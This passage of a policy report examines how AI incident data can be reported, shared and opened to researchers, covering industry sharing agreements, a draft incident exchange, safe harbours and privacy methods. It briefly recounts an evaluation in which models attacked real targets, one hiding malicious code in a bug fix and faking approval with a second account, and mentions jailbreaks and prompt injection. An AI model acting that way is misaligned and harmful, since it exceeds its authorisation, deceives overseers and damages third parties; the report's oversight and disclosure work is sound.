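There is no sign that the standing order made companies collect less driving data. Tesla's cars send it detailed crash data even though this means it must report more crashes, and the number of reports has risen every year. NHTSA expects companies with automated driving systems to monitor all their crashes anyway. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers, complains that its members must review every crash they hear about, and it wants Level 2 reporting to end. It does not say that any member has switched off data collection to avoid the duty.

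The likely reason is that the data are too valuable to give up. One of Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees called data "the new gold," because the first company to solve a driving problem is the first to sell the solution. A company that stopped recording crashes would avoid some legal trouble but lose examples it needs to improve its software. The duty to report seems to have affected disclosure instead, since Tesla filed its reports but redacted the useful parts.

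This evidence is limited because no study has compared what companies logged before and after 2021, and rapid growth in the number of equipped cars could hide a reduction in what each car records. The order also does not require a carmaker whose driver assistance sends back little data to improve its recording, or to investigate further after it files a report. Such a company has less commercial need for the data and would report more crashes if it collected more, so it is more likely to avoid collecting data in the way economic models predict.

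An AI developer that trains on consumer chats needs them much as Tesla needs driving footage, and would probably keep collecting them under a reporting duty. The same developer may not train on a bank's coding sessions, in which case it would store them mainly for safety and security. A reporting law modelled on the standing order would need a separate requirement to keep such logs.

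## Can developers, researchers and evaluators share the data without giving it away?

Self-driving car companies mostly keep their road data from one another because it shows how they work. AI developers have the same worry, but an attacker banned by one developer can move to another's model the same day. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, though only sixth in cost-effectiveness.

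### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

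- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as groups that try to steal or manipulate a model, and their methods
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking or at helping to make biological weapons

A chatbot's bad medical advice to one user would probably fall outside all three.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including detecting misuse, designing evaluations and fixing known safety gaps. A developer that learns of a competitor's jailbreak may test its own model for the same weakness, but may not use the information to improve its product in other ways. With this limit, the company that found the jailbreak loses less by sharing it. The limit would be hard to enforce, since the engineers who fix safety gaps may also work on the product.

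The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a developer discovers that a thief is using a bank's coding agent through a stolen account. Response is closing the account and helping the bank recover. Reporting is notifying a government body that a qualifying incident has occurred, which the law usually requires. Sharing is telling other developers how the thief divided up the requests, so that they can look for the same pattern. The Forum stated in slides for a government workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

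The Forum keeps voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting because companies will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. The state laws could have this effect indirectly. A developer that hears about a new attack from a competitor may search its logs and discover that it was a victim too, and that discovery starts a reporting deadline. The Forum would use voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings, and mandatory reports only for clearly defined incidents.

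The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. It names none of them and doesn't say how many items members shared, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved.

### The proposed SAFE exchange

A wider scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a draft. Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach became public, and the alliance asked for comments on the draft on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish guidance, tests and detection rules that anyone could use.

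Members would have to report an AI system that accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it should not. They would also preserve the prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials involved, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The draft has staged deadlines:

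1. Notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and within 72 hours for customers whose data may have been exposed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
2. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. Publish preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate.
4. Give an update on repairs within 90 days.

These triggers fit the 2026 incidents much better than the American state laws do. OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach to California, but SAFE would clearly have covered it. Anthropic explained early on that its models thought their targets were simulated, but under the draft such a belief "does not remove the duty to report it". The staged deadlines partly address the Forum's warning that early reports are unreliable if they require a full analysis of the cause.

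The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI found June's Medicare breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data that followed the Hugging Face incident, and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. SAFE's deadlines could have removed most of the delay between finding the breach and reporting it.

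Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation reporting system. He compared the harness, the software that runs an agent's commands and can monitor everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. The comparison with aviation leaves out the main incentive to report there, which is that many pilots who report their own mistakes have penalties waived. SAFE is a private scheme with no formal protection for companies that report. Its supporters are relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats.

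The alliance's website still listed the proposal as a request for comments in September, and there has been no public sign of its adoption since. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance. It has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not joined by October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). These four could contribute no reports and still read any guidance that SAFE published. The Forum avoids this problem by sharing only among members, but this leaves everyone else uninformed.

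### Competition law, liability and customer contracts

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, since exchanges about prices, customers or product plans can help them collude. Sharing a description of a jailbreak carries little of this risk. But if the developers all agreed to refuse service to a particular company, that company might accuse them of an illegal boycott. The Forum says it built its legal arrangements partly to comply with antitrust law. Under a careful scheme, developers would share the evidence about a suspicious customer and each decide separately what to do.

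Sharing a report creates a liability risk because plaintiffs can later use it to prove that its author and recipients knew about a fault. If ten developers receive a warning and do nothing, plaintiffs can use it against all ten.

Customer contracts limit what developers can share. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, require it to keep a bank's content confidential. Anthropic could probably describe an attack in general terms, but it would need permission to share transcripts that contained the bank's payment code. Under customer-held monitoring, Anthropic would have no readable transcripts to share, so the bank would have to join the exchange. SAFE invites deployers to take part, but sharing would still be subject to existing contracts. A clause that let the developer share details of attacks after removing the customer's content would avoid the need to negotiate permission during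 an emergency.

The US already has a law that reduces some of these risks for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies liability and antitrust protection when they share information about threats, and limits both public records requests for that information and regulators' use of it (Mayer Brown, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, 2025). The law covers indicators of cyber threats and defensive measures. That probably includes the internet addresses and request patterns of the bank's thief, but probably not a report that a model had deceived its own developer or helped someone design a toxin.

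Even this protection is temporary. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions, the latest ending on 11 December 2026. The House passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the Senate's majority leader took the first procedural step on 3 December towards a package that may include the defence bill, but that senators were still negotiating what the package would contain.

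The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that private exchanges might collapse without the Act, but Computer Weekly found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had little effect. That lapse lasted a few weeks, and companies could expect Congress to reverse it, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent lapse would do.

### How company rules limit outside researchers

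Independent researchers usually have no access to a developer's logs, so they have to generate evidence by using the model, which can look like an attack. A researcher who sends 300 variations of a forbidden prompt to measure how often the safeguards fail behaves just like someone who sends them to get the forbidden answer. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so the developer may close the researcher's account, which ends the study and may cut off access to earlier results.

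The usual way to report a security fault is through a company's disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and which faults it wants to hear about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks at all. Among the policies that did mention AI, the willingness to accept a report varied widely with the kind of fault:

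| Fault | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 |

The companies have understandable reasons for these exclusions. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Others said that they could not reproduce such faults or saw no security impact. Paying for every false statement by a chatbot would also be unaffordable. Some companies accept reports of excluded faults through a separate channel, without a reward. But Piao and colleagues found that most public AI incidents concern harmful content, which suggests that the policies do the least to encourage reports of the most common kind of incident.

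Many researchers also lack legal protection. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test its product in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others, so about a fifth of all 264 companies offered one.

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a broader version in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers legal wording that developers could adopt, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a plan for a central body to pass each report to every affected company. At present, researchers have to do that themselves. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* notes that reporting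 a flaw to one developer doesn't inform the others, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

The main objection to protecting researchers' accounts is that attackers could pose as researchers. Developers could ask researchers to register beforehand, but they could then turn away their critics, so a university or another independent body would be a better judge of applications. Even under a generous safe harbour, researchers see only the failures they can produce themselves and cannot tell how often ordinary users encounter them.

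### Data that needs no developer's permission

Researchers can ask users to donate their chats, which many services let users download. Donors can include conversations from before the study began, when they did not expect anyone to watch. But people who volunteer differ from those who don't, and they can leave out embarrassing conversations, which may be the ones about illness, sex or crime. A bank employee usually has no right to donate the bank's coding sessions.

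WildChat's creators avoided this selective donation by asking for consent first. They offered free access to OpenAI's models through a public website in exchange for permission to publish users' conversations. This attracted people who knew about the site and either did not mind publication or did not read the notice. The data also becomes outdated, and Williams and colleagues got less accurate forecasts from it than from recent private data. It consists of chats, so researchers can learn little from it about agents that work for hours with files and tools.

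Public incident databases record harm that somebody noticed. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and editors review each one. It held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024, according to Piao and colleagues. Such databases favour famous companies and newsworthy failures. If an agent corrupts a company's accounts without attracting attention, the incident will probably never be recorded.

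The public records also lack detail. The security company Manifold Security compiled 59 public cases of agents that took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Researchers therefore could not use most of these cases to tell whether a new model had fixed an old fault. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the US standards agency NIST plans guidance on logging and evidence for AI incidents. This guidance could make later records easier to compare.

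### Who should hold an evaluator's transcripts?

An evaluator that runs its own tests does not have to ask the developer for records. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

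Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report in August, so it had to assess its own model from another organisation's description. The institute could study the evidence without Anthropic's help or interference.

An evaluator has good reasons to keep its own copy, because the developer can't delete it, choose which runs to release or train a model on the test questions. But the developer may need the full transcripts to find the cause of an incident. For instance, it could restart the model partway through them, as Anthropic did after the earlier intrusions. An evaluator without the model's weights might be unable to do this. The organisations that the agents attacked also need to know what happened to them, whoever holds the transcripts.

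The best arrangement is probably for the evaluator and the developer to each hold a copy, with different rights. The evaluator would finish its own analysis, then give the developer the transcripts on the condition that it not train models on them. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the files on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does, so either side could later prove that the other had altered its copy. If real organisations were at risk, the evaluator should warn them and the developer immediately.

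Preparing transcripts for an evaluator can also expose gaps in the developer's own searches, as it did with Anthropic's fourth intrusion.

### Four ways to give access

When the developer holds the data, outsiders can study it without receiving an unrestricted copy. Each method gives up something different.

| Method | What the researcher gets | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
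| De-identification | A copy without names and similar details | Identities, imperfectly | Clues such as file names, addresses and code |
| Secure room | Full transcripts to read but not to take away | The data as a whole, against copying | Time, and access for only a few people |
| Controlled queries | Answers to permitted questions | The text and, with added noise, single sessions | Rare events and unexpected failures |
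| Trusted intermediary | Findings drawn from several companies' data | Each company's records, against its competitors | One large target for hackers and subpoenas |

**De-identification** is the easiest method to use and the least reliable. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one user, Thelma Arnold, from the content of her searches. Chatbot conversations are longer than search queries and often more personal. Removing more text can ruin the evidence, a complaint the publishers suing OpenAI made about their redacted sample. De-identification also does not protect trade secrets unless somebody finds and removes those too.

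**A secure room** can be a real room or a locked-down computer system. Researchers work with the full records inside it, and staff check their results before releasing them. National statistics offices have long offered this kind of access to tax and health records. A secure room is the best of the four options for explaining a single strange failure, because the researcher can read everything the agent did. Its weakness is that researchers have to trust whoever runs it. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from a virtual machine that OpenAI had provided for inspecting its training data. They did not claim that this was deliberate, but an independent host would have removed the suspicion that it was.

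**Controlled queries** let researchers ask questions about the data without seeing the text. A researcher might ask how many of last month's 10 million agent sessions included an unauthorised deletion. If the answers are exact, someone who asks twice, once with a particular session excluded, can learn whether that session included a deletion. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to the answers. Including or excluding one session may then change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*.

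With *ε* = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 and the noise is typically about 3. That makes no practical difference to a true count of 4,000, but a true count of 4 could easily be reported as 1 or 7. Hiding a whole customer that ran up to 100 sessions needs 100 times as much noise, which would obscure even a count of 200. The system must also limit the total number of questions, because a researcher could average out most of the noise by asking the same question 100 times. Queries therefore suit common failures and trends, but they are poor at finding rare disasters and useless for a failure that nobody has thought to ask about.

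**A trusted intermediary** can combine records from competitors, which none of the other methods can do alone. ASIAS does this for airlines. An intermediary for AI data could discover that 300 requests, spread over ten banks and three developers, were versions of one prompt. It might not need all the text. Technology companies already exchange digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, which reveal a match without revealing the rest of a user's files. But rewording a prompt changes its exact fingerprint, so the intermediary would need embeddings or the text itself, and would then hold much more sensitive material. It would need strong security, a clear legal basis for responding to subpoenas, and funding that did not depend on pleasing the developers.

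In all four arrangements, researchers still have to trust that the developer supplied everything. They can partly check this by running some sessions through the service in advance, without telling the developer which ones, and then looking for them in the data. If a fifth of sessions were missing at random, there would be about a 0.1% chance of finding all 30 of 30 planted sessions. The check works best in a secure room, where researchers can search for their own words. It would not detect a developer that removed only the most damaging sessions, unless some of the planted ones were damaging too.
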